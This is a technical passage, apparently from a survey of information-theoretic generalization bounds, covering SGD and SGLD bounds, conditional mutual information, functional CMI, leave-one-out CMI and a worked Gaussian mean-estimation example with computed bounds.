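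The third step of the SGLD argument becomes harder. The chain rule conditions on the perturbed path, so the real weights W_{t−1}, at which SGD computes its gradient, are no longer known exactly. Neu and colleagues compare the run with an independent run on a fresh sample that has the same perturbed history. By the smoothing lemma, the divergence at each step is at most the expected squared distance between the two updates divided by 2ρ². They split that distance into parts, and the final bound on the gap is

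√((4R²/n) Σ_t (η²/ρ²) E[V_t + Γ_t]) + flatness term.

- *Gradient variance*, V_t, is the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and the population gradient (the average gradient over all possible examples) at the real weights. It is small if different examples push the weights in similar directions.
- *Path sensitivity*, Γ_t, is the expected squared change in the population gradient when we add the accumulated noise to the weights. It is the penalty for not knowing the real weights.
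- The *flatness term* consists of the residual terms for the final weights. It is small if noise of variance Tρ² changes the training loss and the population loss by similar amounts.

SGLD actually adds the noise to its weights, so the same proof gives √((R²/n) Σ_t (η²/ρ²) E V_t), with no sensitivity or flatness terms. This is the bound of Pensia and colleagues with L² replaced by the gradient variance. If V_t is 0.04 in the running example, the bound falls from 0.05 to 0.01. Neu and colleagues point out that it can still be weaker than the 2019 bound of Negrea and colleagues, which uses a random part of the training data to predict each gradient. Neu and colleagues also suggest that SGLD doesn't really avoid the sensitivity terms, because noise that disturbs the gradients leads to a higher training loss.

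We can choose the best noise level, as with the surrogate, but more noise does not help with path sensitivity. If the loss is μ-smooth, Γ_t is at most μ²dρ²t, and the ρ² cancels the 1/ρ² in front. The path-sensitivity term is then at most about √2 RμηT√(d/n) at any noise level. With n = 10,000, d = 100, μ = 1 and one pass at η = 0.005, this bound is 3.5. To make it small, ηT has to stay roughly constant as n grows.

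The rates that Neu and colleagues derive for smooth losses reflect this. For one pass with small batches, the common step size 1/√n gives no useful rate, but η of order 1/n gives a gap of order n^(−1/3). With batches of size √n and η of order 1/√n, the rate improves to 1/√n. For η = 1/n, gradient variance 1 and the values above, the bound is still large, about 0.42 with the best choice of ρ. If the loss is also convex and L = 1, two neighbouring runs move apart by at most 2ηL each time the algorithm picks the replaced example. This happens once in the pass, so loss stability gives a bound of 2ηL² = 0.0002.

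### Tighter bounds for SGD

Wang and Mao (2022) removed the path sensitivity term. In their bound, the information depends only on how much each update varies around its overall average. The best noise level then makes the whole bound proportional to the cube root of

(R²T/n) × (total variance of the updates) × (flatness),

where flatness is the difference between the sums of the curvatures of the training loss and of the population loss. With update variance η² and the smoothness bound μd in place of the flatness factor, the bound in the last example falls from 0.42 to 0.26.

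In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes. Smaller batches reduced the generalization gap but increased Wang and Mao's bound. The bound's flatness factor moved in the right direction to some extent, but the variance of the updates grew as the batches shrank. Neu and colleagues had already noted that their own bound improves with larger batches, although practice suggests the opposite.

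Peng and colleagues tighten the bound by adding a shift to the perturbed path. Unlike the Gaussian noise, the shift may depend on everything that happened in the run, including the sample, so they call the result an *omniscient trajectory*. Let D be the difference between the total movement of the weights in this run and its average over runs, and let G be the shift of the final weights. The information part of the bound is

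√(R² E‖D + G‖²/(nTρ²)),

and an extra residual term accounts for the change in loss that G causes. A good G cancels D in flat directions, where moving the weights hardly changes the loss. Generalization should therefore be good if the weights vary between runs mostly in flat directions.

They trained six networks for each setting and found that the new bound followed the gap when they changed the batch size or learning rate. The bound was a few percent above the measured gap, far closer than earlier bounds. It also reflected the improvement from stronger weight decay, which some earlier bounds did not. Part of the gain came from treating the weights' total movement at once instead of adding up variances step by step. Neu and colleagues had expected this simpler approach to be much weaker for SGD.

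The close match is less impressive than it looks. A parameter λ controls how strongly G cancels D, and the comparisons across batch sizes and learning rates use λ = 10⁹, which makes G almost exactly −D. The shifted weights are then almost exactly the initial weights plus the average movement, neither of which depends on the sample. This is the trivial decomposition that Haghifam and colleagues warned about, in which the residual term equals the original network's gap, apart from the approximations used to estimate it.

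Peng and colleagues report that the information part nearly vanishes and that the residual term makes up most of their bound. They say the bound's main limitation is that it depends on population gradients, which they estimate from validation data. Anyone with validation data can estimate the generalization gap directly, so the bound is more useful as evidence about where the gap comes from than as a guarantee available in advance.

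### Variational inference, where the Gaussian is part of the output

Some algorithms return a Gaussian distribution over weights, so we don't need to add any noise to them. *Variational inference* approximates a Bayesian posterior by choosing, from a simple family, the distribution Q that minimizes

E_Q F_S(W) + KL(Q‖P)/n,

where the loss is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to an example. This is the PAC-Bayes objective from an earlier section with λ = n. For neural networks, Q is usually a Gaussian with its own mean m_j and standard deviation s_j for each weight, and SGD adjusts both.

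The SGLD proofs don't carry over to variational inference. In SGLD, each point on the path is drawn from a Gaussian around the previous point, so the chain rule adds finite divergences. In variational inference, the path consists of means and standard deviations, with no Gaussian noise added to them. *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (Wei and Khardon, 2025) therefore fixes all the random choices in training, such as the batches and the draws used to estimate gradients. The algorithm then returns one Gaussian for each sample, and the paper compares the Gaussians for two neighbouring samples directly. Averaging over the random choices afterwards cannot increase the total variation distance.

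For a loss in [0,1], with every standard deviation at least s₀, the expected gap is at most

E‖m − m'‖/s₀ + E‖s − s'‖/s₀ + 2√(E‖s − s'‖₁/s₀),

where m' and s' come from the neighbouring sample and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. The first term is the β/σ of the earlier conversion from argument stability, up to a factor of 2, but here σ is a standard deviation that the algorithm learns.

The last term can be large even when the standard deviations barely change. If a network has a million weights, s₀ = 0.01, and replacing one example changes each standard deviation by 10⁻⁹, the term is 0.63. It is this large because the proof loosely bounds the KL divergence by an expression linear in the change in s. For small changes, the divergence between two Gaussians with the same mean is quadratic in the relative change in s, because the linear parts cancel. Using the quadratic form would reduce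 the term to about 0.00014.

For a loss that is Lipschitz in the weights, Wei and Khardon instead use the Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance here is ‖m − m'‖² + ‖s − s'‖², so the bound does not divide by s₀ and stays useful when the standard deviations are tiny. In both cases, they bound the movement of m and s by summing gradient differences along the training path, as Banerjee and colleagues do for SGLD.

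In experiments on modern network architectures, the bounds were below 1 and tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds tested. They also distinguished training on true labels from training on random ones, and training with data augmentation from training without it. Variational inference averages the logarithms of the predicted probabilities over Q, whereas direct loss minimization averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. Direct loss minimization works well for some other models but poorly for Bayesian neural networks. Wei and Khardon found variational inference more stable, which may explain the difference.

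## Conditional mutual information and stable predictions

Adding noise during or after training keeps I(W;S) finite, but for some easy learning problems no bound based on I(W;S) gives a useful guarantee, however the learner adds noise. A *threshold classifier* gives a number x the label 1 if x ≥ t and the label 0 otherwise. Suppose some threshold labels all the data correctly, and a learner sets t to the smallest training example with label 1. It makes no training errors, and it errs on a fresh point only if that point has label 1 and lies below every training example with label 1. The fresh point and the training examples are n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, so this happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1). For n = 1,000 the expected gap is below 0.001. But the learner returns one of its training examples exactly, so if the data are continuous, I(W;S) is infinite.

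### Why thresholds defeat mutual information

*Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) shows that other learners have the same problem. For any learner that always returns a threshold on the points 1 to N with no training errors, the paper constructs a data distribution for which I(W;S) is at least a constant times (log log N)/n². For a deterministic learner and N = 2^k, the argument has three steps.

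1. For two points i < j, take the sample that consists of n − 2 copies of the point 1 with label 0, then i with label 0, then j with label 1. The learner must return a threshold above i and no higher than j. Enter this threshold in a symmetric N × N table at row i, column j, and put i itself in the diagonal cells.
2. Some row of the table contains at least k + 1 different entries. The proof is by induction. When the domain doubles, its lower half has a row r with k + 1 different entries, all in the lower half, and its upper half has a column c with k + 1 different entries, all in the upper half. The entry where r meets c lies in one of the halves. If it is in the lower half, it is new to column c, and otherwise it is new to row r.
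3. Suppose that at least k/2 of the different thresholds in row r come from samples where r has label 0. (If not, the same argument works with r as the point with label 1.) Let the data distribution put probability 1/(2(n − 2)) on r, spread the same amount evenly over the k/2 points j that produce those thresholds, and put the rest on the point 1. With probability of order 1/n², the sample has exactly the form in step 1. The returned threshold then identifies j, which is worth log(k/2) nats.

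*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removes the factor 1/n² by observing that a learner cannot reveal less information by using the order of the examples. If the order does not matter, a sample with the right contents has constant probability. The resulting rate, log log N, is the best possible, because a learner that picks at random among the thresholds consistent with its sample reveals at most about log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits. This grows so slowly that for 64-bit numbers it is only 7 bits, or 4.9 nats, which gives a mutual information bound of 0.05 on the gap at n = 1,000. On the real line, however, no learner of this kind has a finite bound that holds for every distribution.

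These results cover only learners that return a threshold and fit the sample perfectly. Livni and Moran's theorem, described in an earlier section, also concerns the class of thresholds but has neither restriction. It rules out a useful KL bound even with the best prior, so mutual information bounds fail too. Gaussian noise cannot help, because for any fixed σ the data may all lie in an interval much narrower than σ, which the noisy threshold will usually miss. The quantitative version is weak, though, since according to *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (2020), it implies only that accurate learners must reveal at least about log log log N bits.

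The problem extends beyond one dimension because linear classifiers and neural networks can both represent thresholds. Moran and colleagues use the fact that every class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds.

### Conditioning on pairs of examples

The threshold learner has infinite mutual information because a single real number can carry infinitely many bits, although publishing one training example does almost no harm to generalization. Steinke and Zakynthinou therefore measure only whether an observer can recognize the training examples. Draw n pairs of examples and flip n fair coins U = (U_1, ..., U_n). Coin i decides which member of pair i goes into the training sample. The observer sees all the pairs and the output W, but not the coins. The *conditional mutual information* is

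CMI = I(W;U | pairs),

the information that W gives about the coins once the pairs are known. The pairs exist only in the analysis, and the learner sees an ordinary sample.

CMI is at most n log 2, the entropy of n fair coins. It is also at most I(W;S). W depends on the pairs and the coins only through S, so I(W;S) = I(W; pairs, coins). By the chain rule this equals I(W; pairs) + CMI, and I(W; pairs) is never negative.

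The bound on the gap follows the proof of the Xu–Raginsky bound. The expected gap is the average over pairs of the loss on the unused member minus the loss on the used one. If W were independent of the coins, each difference would be a fixed number in [−1, 1] with a random sign, so their average would be sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/√n. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then gives, for a loss in [0,1],

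|E[F(W) − F_S(W)]| ≤ √(2 CMI/n).

The corresponding bound with I(W;S) is √(I(W;S)/(2n)), so CMI gives a smaller bound only if it is less than a quarter of I(W;S). Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove that E F(W) ≤ 2 E F_S(W) + 3 CMI/n, a much tighter bound when the training loss is close to zero.

For the threshold learner we can calculate CMI almost exactly. Suppose the pairs are fixed and their examples with label 1 are listed in increasing order. Each listed example is in the training sample with probability 1/2, and the learner returns the first one that is. The output's position in this list behaves like the number of fair coin tosses until the first head, whose entropy is 2 log 2, or 1.39 nats. (If two listed examples belong to the same pair, one of them must be in the sample, which only lowers the entropy.) With n = 1,000, the square-root bound on the gap is 0.053 and the bound for zero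 training loss is 0.0042, while the true gap is below 0.001.

The same idea works beyond thresholds. The *VC dimension* v of a class is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way, and it is 1 for thresholds. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that every class has a learner that minimizes training error and has CMI at most v log n + 2. Grünwald and colleagues obtain a similar limit, v log(2n), for the KL divergence in their PAC-Bayes bounds. Their priors work for deterministic learners without added noise because, once we know the pairs, such a learner has at most 2^n possible outputs, and a prior can give each one positive probability.

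CMI cannot guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n, because an algorithm that overfits completely with probability p and otherwise ignores its data has CMI of about pn. CMI also does not add up over successive analyses when later ones depend on earlier results, whereas the constants of leave-one-out KL stability do.

### Stability bounds CMI, at a price

An algorithm that is KL-stable, leave-one-out-KL-stable or mutual-information-stable with constant ε has CMI at most εn. An earlier section showed that each of these conditions gives I(W;S) ≤ εn whenever the examples are independent, even if they have different distributions. Once the pairs are fixed, training example i is equally likely to be either member of pair i, independently of the other examples. The earlier bound therefore applies to the mutual information for each fixed set of pairs, and CMI is the average of these values.

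For such algorithms, CMI bounds the expected gap by √(2ε), twice the bound from I(W;S). The disadvantage is greater for an algorithm that has only total variation stability. With constant ε = 0.01, its CMI is at most 0.01n and the bound is 0.14, but the replace-one identity limits the gap to 0.01. CMI is more useful for algorithms like the threshold learner, which have infinite mutual information and no useful worst-case stability constant.

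### From weights to predictions

Even CMI can be large when a learner generalizes well. Many thresholds usually fit the same sample, so a learner can choose one whose low-order binary digits encode the whole training set. Its CMI is then nearly n log 2, although the threshold is as accurate as before. Deterministic neural networks have a similar problem, since almost every choice of training examples leads to slightly different weights, and the exact weights are enough to tell the choices apart.

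*Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weights with the model's predictions on the paired examples. Its *functional CMI* (f-CMI) is the information that these predictions give about the coins. By the data processing inequality, f-CMI is never larger than CMI, and the bound has the same form. For a binary classifier from a class with VC dimension v < 2n, f-CMI is at most v log(2en/v), where e is Euler's number, unless n is very small. For thresholds and n = 1,000, this limit is 8.6 nats and the bound on the gap is 0.13, whatever information the learner encodes in the threshold's digits.

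The observer must see predictions on both members of each pair. For example, a learner that memorizes its sample and gives one constant answer everywhere else has a large generalization gap, but its predictions on the unused examples contain no information about the coins.

Harutyunyan and colleagues get their best bound by taking one pair at a time:

|E gap| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i E √(2 I(predictions on pair i; U_i)),

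where the information is computed with the pairs fixed and the expectation is over the pairs. In binary classification each term involves two predicted labels and one coin, so we can estimate it by training the model on many random splits and counting. Estimating I(W;S) for a network with millions of weights is practically impossible. Functional CMI also handles ensembles easily. If several models use independent randomness, the f-CMI of any combination of their predictions is at most the sum of the f-CMIs of the models.

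### Gaussian noise on the predictions

If a deterministic model outputs real numbers, such as class scores, the predictions can again reveal the coins exactly. Harutyunyan and colleagues then apply the conversion from the section on Gaussian noise to the predictions. Let f(S, x) be the model's d-dimensional prediction on x after training on S. Define the *prediction stability* β by

E‖f(S, Z_i) − f(S^i, Z_i)‖² ≤ β² for every i,

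where S^i is the sample with Z_i replaced by a fresh example. So β limits how far the prediction on a training example moves, on average, when that example is replaced. The loss is in [0,1] and changes by at most γ‖u‖ when the prediction moves by u. (Here γ is a Lipschitz constant, not loss stability.)

1. *Add noise.* Replace each prediction f(S, x) with f(S, x) + ξ, where ξ is Gaussian with variance σ² in each of the d coordinates, and use independent noise for each input.
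2. *Fix the other coins.* This can only increase the information about U_i, because the coins are independent. The coin now decides between two neighbouring training samples, and the noisy predictions on pair i have one Gaussian distribution for each.
3. *Bound the information.* The information that a draw from one of two distributions gives about a fair coin that chose between them is at most a quarter of the sum of their two KL divergences. Each member of pair i is a training example for one of the two samples and a replaced example for the other, so each prediction moves by at most β in root mean square. By the Gaussian identity, each KL divergence is at most 2β²/(2σ²) on average, and the information is at most β²/(2σ²).
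4. *Bound the noisy gap.* The one-pair bound gives √(2β²/(2σ²)) = β/σ.
5. *Remove the noise.* The change in population loss and the change in training loss together add at most 2γσ√d. The sum is smallest at σ² = β/(2γ√d), which gives

|E gap| ≤ d^(1/4) √(8γβ).

With γ = 1 and β = 0.001, the bound is 0.089 for one output and 0.159 for ten. The dimension d is now the number of outputs, because the noise only has to mask a change in the predictions. The new bound therefore does not depend on the number of weights, whereas the earlier conversion gave 1.68 for a model with a million weights and the same β. This comparison assumes that predictions move as little as weights do. If replacing an example moves the weights by 0.001 but the predictions by 0.01, the bound for ten outputs is 0.50.

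As with the earlier conversion, the replace-one identity gives a much tighter bound on the expected gap, γβ, which is 0.001 in the example.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also bound the average squared gap, in which gaps of opposite sign cannot cancel. This bound requires two further constants, β₁ for how far predictions move on fresh examples and β₂ for how far they move on the other training examples:

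E gap² ≤ 32/n + 12^(3/2) γ√d √(2β² + nβ₁² + nβ₂²).

For one output, n = 1,000 and the values above, the right side is 0.091 if β₁ and β₂ are zero, so the typical gap could be as large as 0.30. If β₂ is also 0.001, the right side is above 1. The two extra terms matter because this proof measures predictions on all n pairs at once.

### Leaving one example out

Rammal and colleagues use a single set of n examples and train on all but one, chosen at random. *Leave-one-out CMI* is the information that the output gives about which example is missing, so it is at most log n. For a loss in [0,1], their bound on the gap is

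(n/(n − 1)) E √(leave-one-out CMI/2).

Evaluating leave-one-out CMI requires n training runs, one for each missing example, whereas choosing one example from each of n pairs allows 2^n different training samples. With n = 1,000, the bound is below 1 only if leave-one-out CMI is below about 2 nats. Its maximum is 6.9 nats.

For deterministic training, Rammal and colleagues add Gaussian noise with covariance Σ to the weights. Let w_u and w_v be the weights learned without example u and without example v. The KL divergence between their noisy versions is ½(w_u − w_v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w_u − w_v). It measures weight stability, with distances taken relative to the noise. For example, a difference of 0.001 adds 0.00005 nats in a direction where the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and 0.02 nats where the standard deviation is 0.005.

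To combine these distances, they prove that

leave-one-out CMI ≤ −E_u log E_v exp(−KL_uv),

where u and v are independent random indices and KL_uv is the divergence above. This formula tolerates outliers much better than a worst-case constant. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 examples have no effect on the weights when we leave them out, but leaving out the last one moves the weights extremely far. Argument stability is then useless, and so is the average of KL_uv. The formula gives about (log n + 1)/n = 0.008 nats, because its value for the outlier is only log n and the outlier is one example in a thousand. The bound on the noisy gap is 0.063.

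The table compares the bounds for noise with standard deviation σ in every direction and a loss in [0,1]. In the first three rows β is how far the weights move, and in the last two it is how far the predictions move. In every row the noise adds a residual term that grows with the square root of the number of noisy coordinates.

| What the observer sees | What the observer must guess | Most information possible | Bound on the noisy gap |
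|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The sample | Infinite | β/(2√2 σ) |
| Weights and n pairs | n coins | n log 2 | β/(√2 σ) |
| Weights and n examples | The missing example | log n | β/(2σ) |
| Predictions on one known pair | One coin | log 2 | β/σ |
| Predictions on n known examples | The missing example | log n | √(2β² + nβ₂²)/(2σ) |

The last row contains β₂ because the observer sees predictions on every example, most of which stay in the training set. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, β₂ is close to zero. But even β₂ = 0.0001 outweighs β = 0.001 when n = 1,000.

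### Experiments on neural networks

Harutyunyan and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network with about 200,000 weights to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s. A fixed random seed made the training deterministic, so bounds based on the weights were infinite or trivial. They estimated the f-CMI bound from 5 draws of the pairs and 30 random splits of each. The bound was below 1 and fairly close to the measured gap even with 75 training examples. Widening the network to about 3 million weights left the results largely unchanged, and with 4,000 examples the wide network had a gap of about 1%.

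They then fine-tuned ResNet-50, a larger image classifier already trained on another dataset, on 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. The gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was also about three times the gap at the smaller sample sizes. When they trained the same network with SGLD, the gap after one pass over the data was about 0.02. The f-CMI bound was about 0.1, and the 2019 bound of Negrea and colleagues, designed for SGLD, was about 0.45.

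But on the handwritten digits, the SGLD bound was better for the first 12 passes. The f-CMI bound was large early in training, when the gap was tiny, and followed the gap closely only later. Harutyunyan and colleagues connect this with membership attacks, in which an attacker uses a model's predictions to find out whether an example was in its training set. Such attacks sometimes succeed against models that generalize well, so predictions can reveal the coins even when the gap is small.

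Rammal and colleagues avoided the repeated random splits by leaving out one example at a time. They too obtained non-vacuous bounds, for deep networks fine-tuned on standard image classification tasks.

The f-CMI estimates need labelled examples that the model never saw, as does the bound that Peng and colleagues computed for SGD with validation data. The estimates are therefore better for explaining the generalization gap than for certifying a model.

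### Losses, and a common framework

Predictions can still contain irrelevant information, so later work keeps only the losses on each pair, or only the difference between the two losses. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) orders the resulting bounds from loosest to tightest: predictions, losses, loss differences, and a version for losses reduced to binary values. This last version describes the gap exactly.

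A simple case shows how an exact formula is possible. Suppose a classifier makes no training errors and has population error p under the 0-1 loss. The loss difference on a pair is nonzero only if the classifier errs on the unused member. This happens with probability p and reveals the coin. When the difference is zero, the coin is still equally likely to be heads or tails. The information is therefore p log 2, and dividing it by log 2 gives the gap. For p = 0.05 the information is 0.035 nats, and the usual square-root formula would give a bound of 0.26. But in this case estimating the information is the same task as estimating the test error. Bounds that use the losses also apply only to the loss function used to compute them, whereas a bound on the CMI of the weights covers every loss in [0,1].

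Lu and colleagues also unify the ways of choosing the training sample. They draw n + m examples and choose n of them at random for training. Setting m = 1 gives the leave-one-out method, and letting m grow without limit connects CMI bounds to ordinary mutual information bounds. Their general theorem includes many known bounds as special cases. Intermediate choices give new bounds, which are tighter than the single-example bounds in two simple learning problems. Leaving out one example reduces the computation but can loosen the bound. They also derive bounds that condition on only one of the n + m examples, which can be tighter than the originals in numerical experiments.

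None of these refinements makes CMI small for every algorithm that generalizes. For some convex problems, gradient descent is stable but has a large CMI (see the section on where Gaussian noise fails). *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) shows that the information in loss differences can be forced to grow in proportion to n only if the dimension does too, up to a logarithmic factor.

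## The quantities compared on one problem: estimating a mean

The sample mean is another algorithm that generalizes well but has a large CMI, in fact the largest possible. If the data are Gaussian, we can calculate every measure of dependence and compare it with the true gap. Bu and colleagues introduced the problem as a test of their single-example bound, and several later papers used it to test improvements.

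The examples are n independent draws from N(μ, s²I) in d dimensions, and the algorithm outputs their average W. The loss of a hypothesis w on an example z is the squared distance ‖w − z‖², so W minimizes the training loss. The numbers below use d = 10, s = 1, n = 1,000 and ‖μ‖ = 1. When we add Gaussian noise ξ to W, the noise has variance σ² = 0.01 in each coordinate, except where we compare several noise levels.

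### The true gap

The population loss is F(w) = ds² + ‖w − μ‖². The mean squared distance from W to μ is ds²/n = 0.01, so the expected population loss is 10.01. Training examples lie slightly closer to W on average than fresh points do, because W is their average. Z_i − W has variance s²(1 − 1/n) in each coordinate, so the expected training loss is 9.99. The gap is therefore 2ds²/n = 0.02. The replace-one identity gives the same subtraction, since each of its terms is the expected loss at a point outside the sample (10.01) minus the expected loss at that point once it is in the sample (9.99).

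Expanding the squares gives another formula for the expected gap:

(2/n) Σ_i E⟨Z_i − μ, W − μ⟩.

So the gap depends only on how W correlates with each example. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2023) show in *Exactly Tight Information-Theoretic Generalization Error Bound for the Quadratic Gaussian Problem* that every weighted average of the examples with nonnegative weights that add up to 1 has the same gap, with or without added independent Gaussian noise. An algorithm that returns Z_1 and ignores the other 999 examples therefore also has a gap of 0.02, although its population loss is 20.

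### Measuring dependence without noise

W is a deterministic function of continuous data, so I(W;S) is infinite. CMI is finite but takes its maximum value, 1,000 × log 2 = 693 nats. Given the n pairs, the 2^n possible training samples all have different averages with probability 1, so W determines every coin flip.

The information about a single example is tiny. W has variance s²/n in each coordinate, and fixing Z_i reduces this to (n − 1)s²/n². For Gaussian variables, the information per coordinate is half the logarithm of the ratio of these variances, so

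I(W;Z_i) = (d/2) log(n/(n − 1)) = 0.0050 nats.

The sum over all examples is 5.0 nats.

Argument stability fails for a different reason. Replacing Z_i with Z'_i moves W by ‖Z_i − Z'_i‖/n, which has no upper limit for Gaussian data, so β is infinite. The typical movement is small, however, with a mean square of 2ds²/n² = 0.00002 and a root mean square of about 0.0045.

### The same measures with noise

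With noise, all the information terms for the mean are finite, and we compute them all with the same variance rule. The table gives the variance of W + ξ in each coordinate before and after we fix the relevant data.

| Quantity | Variance before | Variance after | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the single-example terms I(W + ξ;Z_i) | 0.011 | 0.010999 | 0.455 |
| I(W + ξ;S) | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.477 |
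| Sum of the replace-one terms (the other examples known) | 0.010001 | 0.010 | 0.500 |

The three values are in the order proved in the section on distributional stability. They are close because the noise variance is ten times the variance of W. With σ = 0.01, they would be 4.5, 12.0 and 49.8 nats, so the choice of quantity in a bound matters more when the noise is small.

The average version of argument stability also gives 0.500 nats. By the Efron–Stein inequality, the variance of W is at most ½ × 1,000 × 0.00002 = 0.01, and dividing by 2σ² gives 0.5. The inequality is exact here because W is a sum of independent terms. A worst-case β would require clipping the data. Clipping every example to a ball of radius 6 around the origin would rarely change an example and would give β = 0.012. The information bound nβ²/(4σ²) would then be 3.6 nats, about seven times the bound from the average movement.

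The PAC-Bayes posterior is N(W, σ²I). With the prior N(μ, σ²I), the expected KL divergence is 0.01/(2σ²) = 0.5. This exceeds I(W + ξ;S) by 0.023, which is the KL divergence between the average output distribution (variance 0.011) and the prior (variance 0.010). Moving the prior to the origin adds ‖μ‖²/(2σ²) = 50 nats, bringing the total to 50.5.

A user who does not know μ can still reduce the expected KL divergence below 50.5. A wider prior at the origin, with variance 0.111 in each coordinate, gives 5 log 11.1 = 12.0, but the best width depends on the unknown ‖μ‖. A prior centred on the average of the first 500 examples brings the expected divergence back to 0.5, but has the drawback described in the section on stable algorithms.

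Noise has its largest effect on CMI. Given the pairs, W varies only with the coins, and its variance averages s²/(2n) = 0.0005 in each coordinate. A Gaussian has the largest entropy for a given variance, so the CMI of the noisy mean is at most 5 log 1.05 = 0.244 nats. Without noise, the CMI was 693 nats and the gap was the same. Nearly all of that information was in digits of W too fine to matter for the loss.

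If we add the same noise to the algorithm that returns Z_1, its output carries 5 log 101 ≈ 23 nats of information about the sample, nearly 50 times as much as the noisy mean, but the two algorithms have the same gap. We cannot determine the size of the gap from I(W;S) without knowing more about the loss.

### What the noise costs

For any fixed w and z, the cross term in ‖w + ξ − z‖² averages to zero, so the noise raises the expected loss by dσ² = 0.1 on every example. The training loss and the population loss therefore rise equally, and the signed residual terms cancel. Bounding each term by its absolute value instead gives a total of 0.2, ten times the true gap.

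We need a bound on the gap of the noisy mean to see how much this matters. The squared loss is not sub-Gaussian because its upper tail is too heavy. But we need only its lower tail to bound how far the training loss falls below the loss on fresh data. That tail is no heavier than the tail of a Gaussian with variance R² = 2dv², where v = s² + s²/n + σ² is the variance of each coordinate of W + ξ − Z for a fresh example Z. The method of Bu and colleagues then bounds the gap by √(2R² I(W + ξ;Z_i)).

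| σ | Bound on the noisy mean's gap | Absolute residual terms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.448 | 0 | 0.448 |
| 0.01 | 0.427 | 0.002 | 0.429 |
| 0.063 | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.281 |
| 0.1 | 0.136 | 0.200 | 0.336 |
| 1 | 0.028 | 20 | 20.03 |

Without noise, the bound is 22 times the true gap and shrinks like 1/√n. With absolute residual terms, the best noise level σ is about 0.063 and the bound falls only to 0.281. For large n, the best σ shrinks like n^(−1/3) and the bound like n^(−2/3).

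If the residual terms keep their signs, the second column alone bounds the gap of the original mean. At σ = s it is about 2√2 ds²/n, which has the correct rate and is 1.4 times the true gap. The rate is correct because noise that does not shrink with n reduces the information about each example from order 1/n to order 1/n², and the bound scales with the square root of that information.

We can use such large noise here only because it does not change the expected generalization gap. The squared loss has the same curvature for every example, so the noise adds the same amount to the expected training and population losses, which cancels in the gap. This cancellation is not automatic for a neural network, so the earlier warning about trivial decompositions applies.

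### Published bounds, from 1/√n to the exact gap

In 2019, Bu and colleagues published the bound in the first row of the table. It shrinks like 1/√n, more slowly than the gap, which shrinks like 1/n. According to Zhou and colleagues, the original CMI bound does not shrink on this problem, and its refinements either do not shrink or shrink like 1/√n.

The first improvement used Gaussian noise at every scale. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Chaining and Strengthened Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, build a chain of slightly rescaled noisy copies of W, in which copy k has noise variance s²/(2^k n). The chain runs from almost pure noise to W itself. They write the gap as a sum over links and bound each link by the distance between two neighbouring copies times the square root of the information in the finer copy. The information grows without limit along the chain, but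 only in proportion to k, while the distances shrink like 2^(−k/2), so the sum is finite. The resulting bound is 13s²/n in one dimension, where the true gap is 2s²/n. The method needs no residual term because the noise vanishes along the chain.

A simpler change was to use a different function in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. The loss at a fresh example has a standard deviation of about 4.5 even if W equals μ. The bound multiplies the information by this standard deviation, although it has nothing to do with what the algorithm learned. *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (Wu, Manton and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the excess loss ℓ(W, Z) − ℓ(μ, Z). Subtracting ℓ(μ, Z) leaves the expected gap unchanged, because μ does not depend on the sample, and reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2, which shrinks like 1/√n. In one dimension, once n is large enough,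 the same single-example formula gives at most 2√2 s²/(n − 1), about 1.4 times the true gap. The idea had appeared in 2022 in *Fast Rate Generalization Error Bounds*.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gap in terms of I(W;Z_i). Summed over the ten coordinates, the two bounds place the gap between 0.010 and 0.028, so the information determines it up to a factor of about three. For other losses they propose a condition on the excess loss r. When W and the example are independent, it requires

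log E exp(−ηr) ≤ −cη E r

for constants η > 0 and 0 < c ≤ 1. The resulting bound has no square root, so its information term shrinks as fast as the information itself. Here it gives 7s²/n per dimension. If we impose the condition on the loss instead of the excess loss, the bound for this problem no longer tends to zero.

The first exact match also dates from 2022. *f-divergences and their applications in lossy compression and bounding generalization error* (2022) uses rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a limited amount of information can describe a random quantity. If W has limited variance and carries limited information about Z_i, its correlation with Z_i is also limited, and this correlation determines the gap by the formula above. For Gaussian data with I(W;Z_i) ≤ r_i, the i-th term of the gap is at most 2√(Var(Z) Var(W)(1 − e^(−2r_i/d))), where Var means the total variance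 over all coordinates. With the values above, this bound is exactly 2ds²/n.

In their 2023 paper, Zhou and colleagues reach the exact gap with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality itself.

1. Fix Z_i and consider F(W) − ℓ(W, Z_i). The squares of W cancel, which leaves ds² − ‖Z_i − μ‖² + 2⟨Z_i − μ, W − μ⟩, a linear function of W.
2. Given Z_i, W has distribution N(μ + (Z_i − μ)/n, vI), where v is now (n − 1)s²/n². Take N(μ, vI) as the reference distribution. By the Gaussian identity, the expected KL divergence is ds²/(2n²v), or 0.0050 nats.
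3. Under the reference distribution, the linear function is Gaussian, and its variance averages 4vds². Its constant part averages to zero over Z_i. The inequality gives a gap of at most ds²/(2n²vλ) + 2λvds².
4. At λ = 1/(2nv), both terms equal ds²/n, and the sum is the true gap.

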